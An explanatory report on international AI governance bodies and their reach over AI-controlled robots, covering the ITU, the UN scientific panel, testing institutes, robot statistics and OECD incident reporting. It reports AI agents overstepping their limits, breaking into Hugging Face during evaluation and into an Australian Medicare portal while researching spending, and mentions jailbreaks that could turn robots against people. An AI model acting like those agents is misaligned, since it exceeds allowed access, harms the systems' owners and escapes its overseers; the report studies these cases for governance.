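# International governance of advanced AI and its reach over physical robots

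## What international bodies can do about AI, and what changes when AI controls a machine

International governance of artificial intelligence (AI) consists of the treaties, organisations, technical standards and looser arrangements through which governments jointly deal with a technology that crosses borders. Much of the recent effort concerns frontier AI models, which are general-purpose models at or near the highest capability of their time. Most people use these models through software such as chatbots, coding tools and office assistants, but developers now also use general AI models to control machines such as robot arms and humanoids. Whether an international body may act on those machines depends on its mandate, the text that sets out its powers, the subjects they cover and whom they apply to.

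### The kinds of body

An intergovernmental organisation, such as the International Atomic Energy Agency, is a standing body that states create by treaty. It has a secretariat and a budget, and its member governments take the decisions. The founding treaty sets its powers, which may be extensive or very limited.

A treaty conference is a meeting where states write or revise a treaty. Some conferences recur for decades. Many decide by consensus, which means that no member objects, so one government can block a text that all the others want.

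Standards organisations write technical specifications. The members of the two largest, the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), are national standards bodies, and experts from industry do much of the drafting. A firm may ignore a standard until a law, a contract or a customer requires it.

Regulators and test institutes in different countries also form networks to compare methods and share findings, as national AI safety institutes do. These networks have no legal power of their own, so each agency can use only the powers its government has given it.

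The European Union (EU) is a supranational regulator. Its member states have given it the power to make law, and an EU regulation binds firms in all of them without national legislation. The EU therefore has direct legal power over robot makers that sell in Europe, which UN agencies lack.

The name of a body seldom reveals how much it can do. Five questions get that out of the mandate:

1. Who belongs to it, and which countries or firms that matter are missing?
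2. What does the object clause cover? The object clause is the wording that names the things in the body's charge, such as "AI models" or "wheeled vehicles".
3. Can the body bind, which means create legal duties for states or firms, or can it only recommend?
4. What can it demand to see: declarations, test results, the inside of a factory?
5. What follows a breach?

### The questions applied to the International Telecommunication Union

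The International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the UN agency for digital technologies, makes a useful first case because it both binds and recommends.

Nearly every country belongs to the ITU. Business News This Week's *ITU Member States re-elect Doreen Bogdan-Martin as Secretary-General* (2026) gives 194 member states, alongside more than 1,000 companies, universities, research institutes and civil society organisations. Under the ITU's constitution, each state has one vote at its world conferences. Companies can join as "Sector Members" and help adopt technical recommendations, but the treaty duties fall on states, which must impose them on the operators they authorise.

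The object clause in the ITU's constitution covers "telecommunications of all kinds", and the constitution's rule against harmful interference applies to all radio stations, "whatever their purpose". A robot with a radio link therefore already falls within the ITU's mandate as a transmitter, and its motors do too if their electrical noise disturbs radio reception. The mandate does not cover physical injuries the robot causes. Military radio is mostly outside the mandate because states "retain their entire freedom" over it, though they must avoid interference as far as they can.

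The ITU has since taken up AI without changing that clause. In November 2026, 179 member states met in Doha for the plenipotentiary conference, the ITU's highest decision-making meeting, which is held every four years. According to IT-Online's *Governments strengthen global cooperation on digital technologies* (2026), they agreed to promote secure and interoperable use of AI, support international AI standards and help developing countries build AI skills. Widening the constitution would require an amendment approved by two-thirds of the delegations with a right to vote, and it would bind only the states that ratified it.

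The ITU's binding rules on the use of radio frequencies are in a treaty called the Radio Regulations. ITU says the treaty binds all member states and that governments review it at a world radiocommunication conference every three to four years. Under the ITU constitution, a state that signs a revision but takes no further action must apply it provisionally from the day it enters into force, unless it objected when signing. If the state stays silent for 36 months, it is treated as having consented. This clause is worth studying for anyone drafting a mandate for a fast-moving technology, because it prevents slow ratification from holding up changes to the rules.

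The ITU's recommendations consist of thousands of technical standards, which it calls Recommendations. The ITU describes them as "non-binding" but says that national law can make them mandatory and that operators generally comply anyway, partly because the standards let networks connect with one another. The AI standards that states backed in Doha will presumably also be Recommendations, but the usual reason to comply is weaker for robots, because a robot that ignores a safety recommendation still works, while a telephone network that ignores the standard cannot exchange calls with its neighbours.

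The ITU learns most of what it knows from governments. Jakhu's *Dispute Resolution under the ITU Agreements*, which uses figures from October 2010, explains that states notify the ITU of the frequencies they assign because earlier registrations are protected against later ones. The ITU's Radiocommunication Bureau can analyse a complaint of interference and recommend a remedy, but only if a state asks it to. The ITU has no inspectors, but this does limited harm because radio waves cross borders and neighbours can measure them from outside. An AI model gives off no such signal, so a body with the ITU's powers of inquiry could find out almost nothing about what software a robot runs.

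Jakhu found that the ITU has no power to enforce its rules or impose sanctions for breaches. A current dispute in the Baltic supports his finding. Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania complained to the Radio Regulations Board that transmissions from Russian territory disrupt satellite navigation. Business News This Week's *ITU elects members of ITU Council and Radio Regulations Board* (2026) describes the Board as a 12-member authority that considers appeals in disputes. The Board urged Russia to act at four meetings in a row, according to ITU's *Harmful Interference to Radio Navigation Satellite Service*. At the second, it noted that Russia was causing the interference deliberately, to protect its own infrastructure. At the latest meeting, which ITU's *Minutes of the 101st meeting of the Radio Regulations Board* (2026) date to 23–27 March 2026, the Board "strongly urged" Russia to comply. By then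 the interference had spread to mobile networks in some areas, and Latvia had still received no answer to its reports.

The same Board, with the same rules, did better in the Middle East because the government at fault wanted to settle. Jordan and Egypt had complained about interference that they traced to Israel, and the ITU brought the three governments together in July 2025. Israel then promised to transmit only against an imminent threat to life or critical infrastructure, for no more than 15 minutes at a time. By the Board's 100th meeting, the ITU had recorded no further complaints.

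Arbitration is available, but no state had ever used it when Jakhu wrote. An optional protocol makes it compulsory between the states that join. Under the protocol, the ITU's Secretary-General names an arbitrator for a side that fails to name its own, which the ordinary procedure does not provide for. Jakhu lists 64 parties as of October 2010, including the three Baltic states but not Russia.

### What embodied AI is

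Embodied AI is AI that senses and acts in the physical world through a machine. Writers draw its boundary differently, which would matter to anyone who copied their wording into an object clause. Liu (2026), in *The Biggest Risk of Embodied AI is Governance Lag*, includes industrial robots. Perlo, Robey and colleagues (2025), in *Embodied AI*, define it as the overlap between classical robots and autonomous AI agents, which excludes the many factory machines that lack autonomy and reasoning. They also concede that the term is partly a marketing device.

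Much of the recent progress comes from vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and instructions into robot movements. A language model predicts the next token, a small chunk of text that it handles as a number. Perlo and colleagues describe the robot version as the same kind of prediction applied to control. The model receives camera images and an instruction such as "put the cup in the sink" as tokens, and predicts what should come next. Some tokens stand for movements, such as a small shift of the gripper to the left, though some models produce continuous motor commands instead. A controller then drives the motors to move the arm, the camera takes a new picture, and the process repeats. The same model can attempt another task when given a new instruction, without anyone writing a program for that task. Its developer can also change how the robot behaves by sending it a new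 version of the model, without changing the hardware.

### Three differences for governance

A robot can injure somebody directly, whereas a chatbot's bad advice causes bodily harm only if a person acts on it. Perlo and colleagues put physical risk first among four kinds and divide it into misuse and accidents. On misuse, they cite research showing that robots run by language models can be "jailbroken", meaning that crafted prompts can get round the model's safety rules. An attacker could then make a robot detonate explosives or run into people. If the robot uses a vision-language-action model, an altered scene in front of the camera might have the same effect as a crafted prompt. Their examples of accidents are a humanoid that fails to infer that a full glass of milk will not stay in place on a tilted table, and a model that behaves well in simulation but badly in a real room.

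The other three kinds of risk are informational, economic and social. A mobile robot can carry cameras and microphones into places that fixed devices don't reach, and it can pass on false information as readily as a chatbot. Robots may displace physical labour, and the gains may go to their owners. Robots may also discriminate, make decisions that nobody can explain, foster unhealthy attachments, or cause harm for which no one is clearly liable. Perlo and colleagues accept that many of these risks extend those of AI without a body. The case that robots create new risks is strongest for physical harm, though it rests more on laboratory attacks and plausible mechanisms than on recorded injuries. Perlo and colleagues cite reports of more industrial injuries after AI-controlled robots arrived, but give no rates. An international body set up to deal with harmful content could address the informational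 risks of robots without covering physical injuries.

A robot's body is a manufactured product, so it also comes under product law, which sets the requirements a maker must meet before selling a machine. Robots therefore have regulators that chatbots never had. Liu lists two binding EU laws, the AI Act for AI systems and the Machinery Regulation for machinery, and Perlo and colleagues complain that the overlap between them "creates confusing and tangled requirements". The bigger problem is probably that conformity assessment, the check that a product meets its legal requirements, works best on products that don't change afterward. Perlo and colleagues point out that high autonomy and continuous learning disrupt this kind of testing. A robot that receives a new model after the check may differ in important ways from the machine that was assessed.

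Liu argues that embodied AI separates the place of control from the place of impact. A cloud, model or platform provider shapes what the machine can do, while the effects on jobs, safety and the local economy appear wherever the machine works. Suppose a laboratory in one country trains a robot's model, a factory in another builds its body, and a warehouse in a third runs it. An update from the laboratory makes the robot's arm swing too fast, causing an accident. The labour inspector at the warehouse can have the robot switched off but has no authority to ask the laboratory what it changed. The AI regulator in the laboratory's country might have that authority but never hears of the accident.

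Liu worries mainly about jobs and market power, with safety as one concern among several. The market argument relies on studies by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development and the British competition authority of AI markets in general, not robots. Liu also grants that older automation had layers of suppliers, and that economy-wide scale effects are possible but have not yet been observed. The safety argument needs much less to be true, because one bad update from abroad is enough to cause harm.

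### How far general-purpose robots have got

General-purpose robots are meant for many tasks and are usually run by a general AI model. Humanoids are the best-known kind. Liu writes that systems built on general models are "largely at the research, pilot, or early-commercial stage" and warns that data on their deployment are still limited. Press reports from 2026 are consistent with this, though most of their figures come from the companies that make or use the robots.

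The closest thing to routine work is at ZhaoFeng Mechanical, a Chinese maker of wheel bearings. According to City News Service's *New Labor Clocks In*, about a dozen Kuavo humanoids there have spent a year moving parts in and out of machines, with a success rate above 98 percent over more than 60,000 parts. One loading cycle takes them 35 to 40 seconds, compared with about 15 for a skilled worker. If each part took one cycle, 60,000 parts would take only around 600 hours, or about 50 hours per robot over the year.

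Volný's *Humanoidi v autofabrikách zatím prohrávají s lidmi* reports that in BMW's pilot at Spartanburg in the United States, a Figure 02 robot loaded 90,000 sheet-metal parts over eleven months and more than 1,250 hours of work. It did only that job, in a space BMW had prepared for it. A different part or an unexpected position can slow a humanoid down or stop it. So these robots are designed to be general-purpose but, for now, are used for a single task. An object clause would class them with ordinary factory equipment if it were based on the work they do each day, but not if it were based on what their models could be told to do.

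Other companies are at an earlier stage. Tesla announced in its report of 21 October 2026 that production of its Optimus humanoid had begun, but La Opinión's *Del prototipo a la fábrica* reports that this year's units will stay inside the company for testing and data collection, and that Elon Musk still calls reliability a central obstacle. On 20 October, the farm-equipment maker AGCO and Agility Robotics announced a commercial agreement to pilot Agility's Digit robot. The pilot is expected to start in 2027, according to Under30CEO's *Humanoid Robots Head to the Factory Floor at AGCO*. Renault wants ten humanoids at work by the end of 2026 and 350 a year later, Volný reports, while Hyundai is aiming for 2028. There is even less information about robots in homes. Dr. Web's *Vom Demo-Video zur Serienproduktion* reports that, as of May 2026, the manufacturer 1X planned its first deliveries to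 customers within the year, and Figure was sending its new robots to its own researchers, to data collection and to household pilots.

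## Establishing the facts: scientific panels and robot counts

Most of what outsiders know about humanoid robots in workplaces comes from the companies that build or use them. Governments that want independent evidence can use scientific panels' assessments of AI research or statistics on industrial robots. The UN's panel currently writes mainly about software, and the robot statistics don't include which software the machines run.

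### The UN Scientific Panel's mandate

The UN General Assembly set up the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI by consensus on 26 August 2025, in resolution A/RES/79/325. The Panel must write an annual report on the opportunities, risks and impacts of AI, and may issue thematic briefs when it thinks them necessary. It presents the annual report to the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a UN forum open to all member states.

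According to the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *FAQ*, an open call for members drew more than 2,600 applications from over 140 countries. The selectors looked first for expertise in AI and related fields, then for a balance of disciplines, regions and genders, with "due consideration" for governments' nominees. The Secretary-General proposed a list of 40, and the General Assembly appointed them to three-year terms in February 2026. No more than two members share a nationality. Members serve in a personal capacity and must disclose potential conflicts of interest. Their findings do not need UN approval.

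The Panel may not set rules, enforce standards or prescribe policy. At the launch of its first report, a journalist asked why the Panel had not proposed an international body to examine new models before release. Co-chair Yoshua Bengio answered that recommendations would politicise the Panel's work and damage its ability to supply evidence, according to an automatic transcript from the United Nations. The other co-chair, Maria Ressa, called the report the minimum on which all 40 members agreed. This restraint should make the findings easier for rival governments to accept, but it also means that a risk may be serious even if the report does not warn about it.

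Tony Oweke, who once negotiated on AI at the UN for a bloc of 134 developing countries, argues that governments need assessments attuned to political realities, while scientists need freedom from political influence. Balancing these needs is delicate, he writes in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN’s AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* (2026), and institutions that fail to do so lose authority.

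The mandate of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI covers artificial intelligence in general, and therefore AI that runs a robot. In its preliminary report, the panel (2026) quotes the resolution's rule that its activities are "limited to the non-military domain". The panel interprets this rule as excluding lethal autonomous weapons, and the malicious use of chemical and biological technologies where this concerns the military domain.

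The exclusion depends on an AI system's purpose, so it is awkward to apply to machines with both civilian and military uses. The Panel could presumably assess a four-legged robot that inspects a refinery, but not the same robot once an army buys it for combat. If researchers found that the robot's model was easy to jailbreak, the finding would apply to both uses, and the quoted wording leaves unclear how much of it the Panel could report.

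The Panel's working method probably limits it more. It synthesises existing research, and its mandate gives it no power to demand data from companies. If nobody has studied how often updates make robots unsafe, the Panel can only point out the gap.

### What the Panel has written about robots

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) released its preliminary report on 1 July 2026 and plans its first comprehensive report for 2027. The preliminary report covers seven domains:

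- AI science and its likely course
- uses in science, health, education and agriculture
- the economy
- security, systems and the environment
- human rights, information and democracy
- culture, individual autonomy and child safety
- management, governance and reliability

The Panel does not give robots a domain of their own and discusses them in only a few lines of a nearly 60-page document. It lists interaction with physical systems among AI's current limitations, names robotics as a field where systems learn by interacting with the world, and expects AI and robotics to become integrated in the medium term.

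The Panel gives a little more attention to two related kinds of machine. It reports that self-driving laboratories, which automate experiments, have achieved more than ten times the data throughput in materials discovery. It presents this as evidence about the speed of science and does not discuss whether the equipment is safe. It also raises concerns about AI toys, including their effects on children's emotional development and privacy. The Panel does not discuss physical injuries caused by machines in either passage.

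The report's account of economic history may partly explain this. The Panel contrasts earlier automation, which transformed physical labour, with AI, which it describes as the first technology to affect cognitive work on a massive scale. That contrast fits chatbots well, but it places physical automation in the past just as developers are starting to put general models into robots.

Some of the Panel's other findings would apply to robots with little change. It writes that evaluators must examine the whole deployed system, including its tools, environment and users, rather than the model alone. For a robot, that system would surely include the body. The Panel also asks how liability and safety frameworks can adapt to models that update weekly. Software updates create the same difficulty for a robot that has already passed its safety checks.

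### The evidence dilemma

The Panel calls the central problem the "evidence dilemma". Governments need evidence to make good decisions about AI, but by the time the evidence exists it may be too late to act on it. The Panel cites the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a separate assessment by Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, for this argument. That series is older than the Panel. DSIT, the British science ministry, published the interim version, the *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI*, and the first full report followed in January 2025, ahead of an AI summit in France. Bengio is both first author of the 2026 edition and co-chair of the Panel, so agreement between the two assessments is weaker evidence than agreement between unconnected groups would be.

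Liu traces a similar idea to David Collingridge's 1980 book on the social control of technology. A technology is easiest to shape before anyone fully knows its consequences, and harder to control once society depends on it. Governments may have more time with robots than with chatbots, because each robot deployment needs capital, safety certification, installation and maintenance. But Liu warns that once these physical obstacles are overcome, improvements could spread through software updates faster than regulators can adjust. The years of slow installation would then be the best time to start collecting data.

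The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI can publish thematic briefs without waiting for its annual report. It released the first on 21 September 2026, about AI agents that broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while OpenAI was evaluating them. According to the Panel's summary of the brief, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), three conditions came together outside a laboratory: a misaligned goal, the capability to pursue it, and an environment that allowed it. The Panel does not predict a severe loss of control, but it finds that stopping this incident is no assurance that people can reliably control AI agents.

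The Panel defines loss of control as people being unable to reliably steer, limit or stop an AI system that acts on its own. A robot that kept moving after its operator told it to stop could meet that definition.

The Panel has suggested that later briefs cover the environment, child safety, the effectiveness of governance instruments, and uses of AI in space, quantum technology, courts and financial markets. It leaves the list open and says it will take on tasks that member states set. A brief on civilian robots would therefore need data but no new resolution.

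### What robot statistics count

The best-known figures come from the International Federation of Robotics (IFR), an industry association. Liu cites IFR data showing that China installed 295,045 new industrial robots in 2024, or 54 percent of global demand, which implies roughly 546,000 installations worldwide. Liu also cites a September 2025 IFR press release with the headline figure of a record 2 million factory robots in China, which is the total stock rather than one year's installations.

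The IFR also publishes robot density, which relates the stock to the size of the workforce:

Robot density = industrial robots in operation ÷ manufacturing employees × 10,000

In 2024 there were 177 robots per 10,000 factory workers worldwide and 204 in Asia. A country with 50,000 robots and 2 million factory workers would have a density of 250. If 400,000 of those workers left and no robots were added, the density would rise to about 313. A higher density can therefore reflect fewer workers as well as more robots. The calculation excludes robots in homes and hospitals.

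For AI oversight, the bigger weakness is that the statistics count every industrial robot as one unit, whatever controls it. They do not show whether a robot runs a general model, which tasks it took over from workers, or who can update its software. If the dozen Kuavo humanoids at ZhaoFeng's bearing factory counted as industrial robots, they would look the same in the statistics as a dozen welding arms.

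Suppose a developer discovers that one version of its model sometimes makes robot arms swing too fast. An authority with the IFR's data would know roughly how many robots the country's factories use, but not how many of them run the faulty version, where they are, or which company could replace it.

A count of "embodied AI" would depend on the definition used. Liu's definition would include all of China's factory robots, while Perlo and colleagues' would exclude many of them. A reporting law would do better to avoid the term and require firms to report something they can check, such as whether a robot's model can take on a new task from an instruction.

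### Observational lag

Liu uses "observational lag" to mean the time it takes public institutions to reliably see robot deployments and their effects on people's tasks. This lag can delay the government's response, because a government is unlikely to investigate or help workers before it notices a change. Liu proposes measuring the lag by how often firms report, how late the reports arrive, and what share of deployments they cover. Monthly reports would still leave a serious lag if they covered only a tenth of the robots in use.

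A robot can take over tasks without eliminating a job, which makes its effects on work hard to establish. In Liu's example, mobile robots take over transport within a warehouse while workers continue to pick, pack and check goods. Employment statistics still show the same occupation, and they usually do not record which tasks a worker has stopped doing. The effects may appear first in wages, hours or the pace of work.

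Technical standards alone do not solve this. China's February 2026 standards plan for humanoids and embodied intelligence covers six areas, but Liu notes that it does not itself create regular reporting on deployments or their effects on labour.

Liu has not measured the lag in any country, and concedes that sparse data do not prove that general-purpose robots are spreading quickly. Better reporting would be useful even if deployments turn out to be rare, because a government could then avoid writing rules for a problem it does not yet have.

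### What a deployment report would contain

Liu would require regular reports from large robot users, robot installers and platform operators in sectors highly exposed to automation. The first six rows of the table contain Liu's minimum entries. The seventh is an addition that a safety authority would need.

| Entry | What an authority could do with it | What a competitor might learn |
|---|---|---|
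| System and model version | Find machines that run a faulty version | Which technology the firm uses |
| Provider and installer | Know whom to question after an accident | Who the firm's suppliers are |
| Deployment site | Send an inspector | Where the firm is automating |
| Affected tasks and workflow changes | See which work is moving to machines | How the firm organises production |
| Operating hours | Calculate accident rates | How heavily the firm uses its robots |
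| Aggregate workforce figures | Notice falling hours or employment | How much labour the firm needs |
| Who can update the model, and when they last did | Trace a change in behaviour to its source | How often the supplier changes the product |

With data on operating hours, researchers could calculate the injury rates that Perlo and colleagues lacked. Without those rates, nobody can tell whether more injuries mean that robots have become more dangerous or just that there are more of them. Liu's minimum list omits accidents, although a proposed warehouse pilot includes safety incidents.

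Under the pilot, reports could also lead an authority to open a review. It would do so if the robots' operating hours rose by more than 20 percent within a year while workers' hours on the affected tasks fell by more than 10 percent. It would also open one if a single platform controlled more than half of the automated workflow capacity in a regional market. The first test includes workers' hours because a growing warehouse could exceed the threshold for robot hours without displacing anyone. Liu presents these thresholds as illustrations, without empirical validation.

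### The burden on firms and their secrets

Reporting would take firms time and money, and Liu doesn't estimate how much. The proposal would scale the duty to the size of the deployment, the sector's exposure and the risk, so a small experiment would carry a lighter burden than a large fleet. Some entries would also be easier to record than others. A firm should already know its supplier, site and model version, and software can log the robot's hours. Recording workers' hours by task is harder, and could require a firm to watch its staff more closely.

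To protect commercial secrets and workers' data, Liu would restrict access to the reports and combine their figures into sector totals. These totals hide individual firms' figures only if enough firms contribute to them. If Renault were the only carmaker in its country to use humanoids, the national total for car plants would be Renault's own figure. For now, authorities would have to keep detailed records confidential and publish only broad or delayed totals.

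Some firms already publish similar information when it makes them look good. The published figures for BMW's pilot include parts loaded and hours worked, and those for ZhaoFeng's include a success rate. This weakens the claim that such numbers must always stay secret. But voluntary disclosure is not enough, because companies have little reason to publicise failed pilots.

The case is strongest for a confidential register of large fleets that records the model version, provider, site and who can send updates. It would cost relatively little and let an authority trace a dangerous fault. The case for detailed reporting on workers' tasks is weaker until pilots show what it costs and whether the thresholds identify real problems. Even a simple register would need checks. Liu recommends auditable machine data and third-party verification because firms might manipulate their reports.

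Neither the IFR nor the UN Panel can compel a company to report, so the duty would have to come from national or EU law. Liu would base it mainly on market access and where a robot operates, because the company that supplies the robot's model may be abroad. A country could then require the information as a condition of selling or using the robot, even if it had no legal power over the foreign company. An international body could help by agreeing a common reporting format, so that two countries whose robots use the same faulty model would recognise that they share it.

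## Testing AI models and reporting incidents across borders

A register can show which model a robot runs, but not whether that model is safe. Governments can find that out by testing models or collecting incident reports. Both methods depend heavily on the companies that develop the models, which decide what outsiders may test and are often the first to know about an incident.

### The network of testing institutes

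The main international group for government testers is the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Its ten members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. It started in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes and took its present name after talks in San Diego in December 2025. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* describes the name change as a renewed focus on the science of measurement, with Britain as coordinator.

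China is not a member, so if the network agreed on a way to test robots, it would do so without the largest market for them.

The members remain national bodies with national aims. NIST (2026), the US standards institute that houses the American member, wrote that its centre would use the network's discussions to "advocate for U.S. interests". That centre has since become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*. The new name fits a presidential order of 29 September 2026 that directs federal agencies to write "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence", except in statutes (Crowell & Moring, *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord*, 2026). Because official labels can change suddenly, an object clause should define the technology by what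 it does.

The network's recent work is mostly about method. AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), from Britain's AI Security Institute, describes a meeting in Seoul that coincided with the network's first guide to best practice. The guide covers four things:

- defining what a test is for and choosing suitable benchmarks, which are standard sets of tasks
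- using the same settings and scoring rules, so that two institutes can compare results
- drawing out the most a model can do, since a poorly prompted model may look weaker than it is
- keeping logs and finding errors in the test itself

Individual members also published papers. The Canadian institute argued for openness about methods, except where details would help an attacker. The French institute advised testers with little time or money to start by identifying which decision a result could change. The paper most relevant to robots came from the Singaporean institute and explained how to test a whole AI system instead of the model alone.

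### How an institute gets a model to test

The network cannot order a developer to hand over a model. Outside the EU, whose AI Office has legal powers over general-purpose models, access mostly depends on the developer's consent. The Straits Times' *OpenAI backs Singapore’s call for AI incident transparency* reports that the US and Britain have arrangements to evaluate models before public release. In June 2026, the US president ordered a system for examining frontier models before release, but Crowell & Moring call it voluntary.

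Membership of the network does not bring the same access. Singapore's October 2026 agreement with the developer Anthropic covers technical exchanges on evaluation, testing standards and incident response, but it does not give Singapore priority access to unreleased models.

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and Nvidia agreed to work with an independent external auditor or evaluator, among other steps, in a voluntary accord with the White House on 29 September. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) reports that outside evaluators face an imbalance of power and possible conflicts of interest because no uniform rules govern their work with the companies they assess.

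The signatories include Google and Nvidia, which both develop robot models, but not the robot developers Tesla, Figure, Agility Robotics and 1X. The controls that Crowell & Moring list concern cybersecurity, biological and chemical threats, and models that gain access to computer systems without permission. A company could keep those promises without ever letting anyone test whether its robot stops when a person steps in front of it.

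### What a robot test would have to measure

CAISSI worked with the company Scale AI on DualChem, a benchmark for ordinary language models with 600 questions about chemistry that could serve harmless or harmful ends. Scale tested about 30 frontier models, which were generally about 50 percent accurate, with the best at roughly 67 percent. The models also tended to answer questions they had flagged as potentially dangerous. Scale keeps the questions private so that developers can't train their models on them.

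A robot model could fail in a similar way, by recognising a hazard and carrying on with the task. A list of questions could test whether the model recognises the hazard, but not whether the arm stops in time. That also depends on the brakes, the controller, the camera, and the weight of the arm and its load, so a model that is safe in a light arm might be dangerous in a heavy one.

Evaluators already struggle to generalise from tests of software. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies loss of control over AI, told NPR that test results may reveal little about behaviour outside the settings tested. Anka Reuel, a doctoral researcher at Stanford, said that each step from a model to a whole system, and then to several agents, adds sources of variation. With robots, the floors, lighting and people around them also vary.

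Physical trials also take time. If a robot completes *n* independent trials without a failure, its true failure rate could still be as high as about 3/*n*, at 95 percent confidence. To show that a dangerous failure happens less than once in 1,000 attempts, a tester needs about 3,000 trials without a failure. The humanoids in ZhaoFeng's bearing factory take roughly 40 seconds to load a part. At that speed, 3,000 trials would take 33 hours. Showing a rate below one in a million would take 3 million trials, or nearly four years of continuous operation by one robot. A simulator would be much faster but less reliable, and any update to the model would put the earlier results in doubt.

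Tests would also have to include deliberate attacks, such as jailbreaks.

AISI's account of the Seoul meeting does not mention robots and names AI agents as the next priority. Even so, an institute may be testing robot models on its own. The network's published aims do not rule this out, since "advanced AI" is broad enough to include such models. To test them, institutes would need equipment, robot specialists and the consent of companies that have so far had little reason to deal with the institutes.

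### The OECD's incident form and monitor

Testing will miss some faults, so governments also need to hear about failures after the fact. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose members are mostly wealthy democracies, has designed a common form for this. Perset, Aranda and Rispal (2025), in *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents*, define an AI incident as an event in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system leads, directly or indirectly, to one of four kinds of harm:

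- injury or harm to people's health
- disruption of critical infrastructure
- violations of human rights, or breaches of laws protecting fundamental, labour and intellectual property rights
- harm to property, communities or the environment

An injury caused by an AI-controlled robot clearly counts as an AI incident, so the definition needs no extension. An event that could plausibly lead to an incident is an AI hazard. A robot arm swinging through a space where a worker stood a minute earlier would be a hazard.

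The OECD chose the form's 29 entries from 88 candidates in four existing databases and classification schemes. Seven are mandatory for anyone who files a report: title, description, the AI system's part in the event, details of the person reporting, supporting material, severity, and type of harm. The framework does not require anyone to file a report.

The optional entries include the date, the country, the developer, and the name and version of the AI system, so someone could file a complete report about a crushed hand without identifying the model that moved the robot. Making the version optional probably makes sense for members of the public, who may not know it, but is a poor choice for robot makers and employers, who should know it. Perset and colleagues allow others who adopt the framework to make more entries mandatory, so a national authority could require the model version, the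 type of robot and the date of the last update without a new OECD decision.

The OECD also runs the AI Incidents Monitor, a public database meant to give policymakers evidence about AI's harms. When Perset and colleagues wrote, it gathered cases from reputable news media, and the OECD planned to open it to direct submissions. A database built on news reports will miss incidents that no journalist hears about. It may also reflect what the press finds interesting more than what happens most often, since a chatbot scandal gets news coverage more easily than a broken finger in a warehouse.

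### The G7's Hiroshima reports

The G7, a group of seven large advanced economies, has a separate scheme for companies. Under the Hiroshima AI Process, developers can publish reports on how they apply an international code of conduct for advanced AI. The OECD built the reporting framework at the G7's request. The framework covers seven themes, including risk evaluation, information security, transparency, and governance and incident management.

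Organisations report voluntarily under the OECD's Hiroshima AI Process Reporting Framework. According to the OECD's *Inside AI risk management*, they published 25 reports in 2025 and submitted another 31 between June and September 2026, after the OECD simplified the questions and widened them to cover AI agents. IT-Online's *OECD launches streamlined Hiroshima AI Process Reporting Framework* (2026) reports that more than 50 companies have pledged to take part and that the OECD invites yearly updates.

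These reports describe a company's procedures and are not a channel for urgent warnings. Version 2.0 of the scheme is open to companies that deploy AI as well as those that develop it, so a robot maker could use it to explain how it checks updates.

### The Medicare breach, date by date

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent broke into a website that publishes statistics about Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI had asked the agent to research medical spending. The agent first tried and failed to get non-public data from another Australian health agency, then got into the Medicare website and retrieved public and non-public files. OpenAI said it found no evidence that the agent had reached patient records.

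Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs what happened next, using emails and text messages that the government released to parliament. The table gives Australian dates.

| Date in 2026 | Event | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent breaks into the portal | 0 |
| 12 August | By now OpenAI's security team has recorded the breach internally | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails a public inbox for security tips | 83 |
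| 11 September | Staff at Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal, find the email | 84 |
| 15 September | The agency confirms the weakness, tells the national cyber authority and takes the portal offline | 88 |
| 19 September | The prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute learn of the breach | 92 |

Prime Minister Anthony Albanese dated the breach to 18 June, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Agent Hacked Australian Medicare Portal, Says Report*. That date makes the delay 84 days. The difference is presumably due to time zones, since the agent broke in before dawn in eastern Australia, when it was still 18 June in San Francisco.

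OpenAI did not know for up to 54 days what its agent had done. It found the breach only because it was reviewing old records after its agents' attack on Hugging Face in July. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, told reporters that the review covered 50 petabytes of data and that AI flagged material for people to examine. After finding the breach, OpenAI took 29 days to tell Australia. Lehane conceded that the company should have been much faster.

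A legal deadline would have shortened only part of the delay. If OpenAI had had to report within 72 hours of discovery, Australia would have heard by about 15 August. Shortening the first 54 days would have required better monitoring of the agents while they ran. Australia's own systems had not detected the intrusion either, and Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that the government's investigation will examine why. The last five days of delay before the portal went offline occurred partly because the warning went to an ordinary inbox, which a named contact in each government could have prevented.

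### Which channel applied

None of the international arrangements required OpenAI to tell Australia about the breach. The Australian AI Safety Institute belongs to the same network as its American counterpart, but the network exists to compare test methods, and the institute learned of the breach from Australian government staff. The Hiroshima framework deals with company practices. Anyone could have filled in the OECD's form, though it is unclear whether the breach was an incident or only a hazard, because OpenAI found no sign that personal information had leaked.

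National rules left similar gaps after the attack on Hugging Face. *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, from the AI governance research centre GovAI, reports that Californian officials said the attack fell below the state's threshold for mandatory reporting. OpenAI notified EU authorities, but EU rules do not require an independent investigation or make developers routinely share the lessons with competitors.

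Since then, companies and governments have started to write procedures. In September OpenAI announced that it would publish simple cases of unexpected model behaviour within six business days and cases needing minor investigation within twelve. Gulf News' *OpenAI launches framework to report unexpected AI model behaviour* notes that the company set no timetable for complex cases, which may involve notifying outsiders. In October a White House task force said that developers must immediately disclose incidents involving their models, according to Hoefer's *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (2026). Task force officials are still designing the process, which will send reports to the US government and not to a foreign government whose systems were affected.

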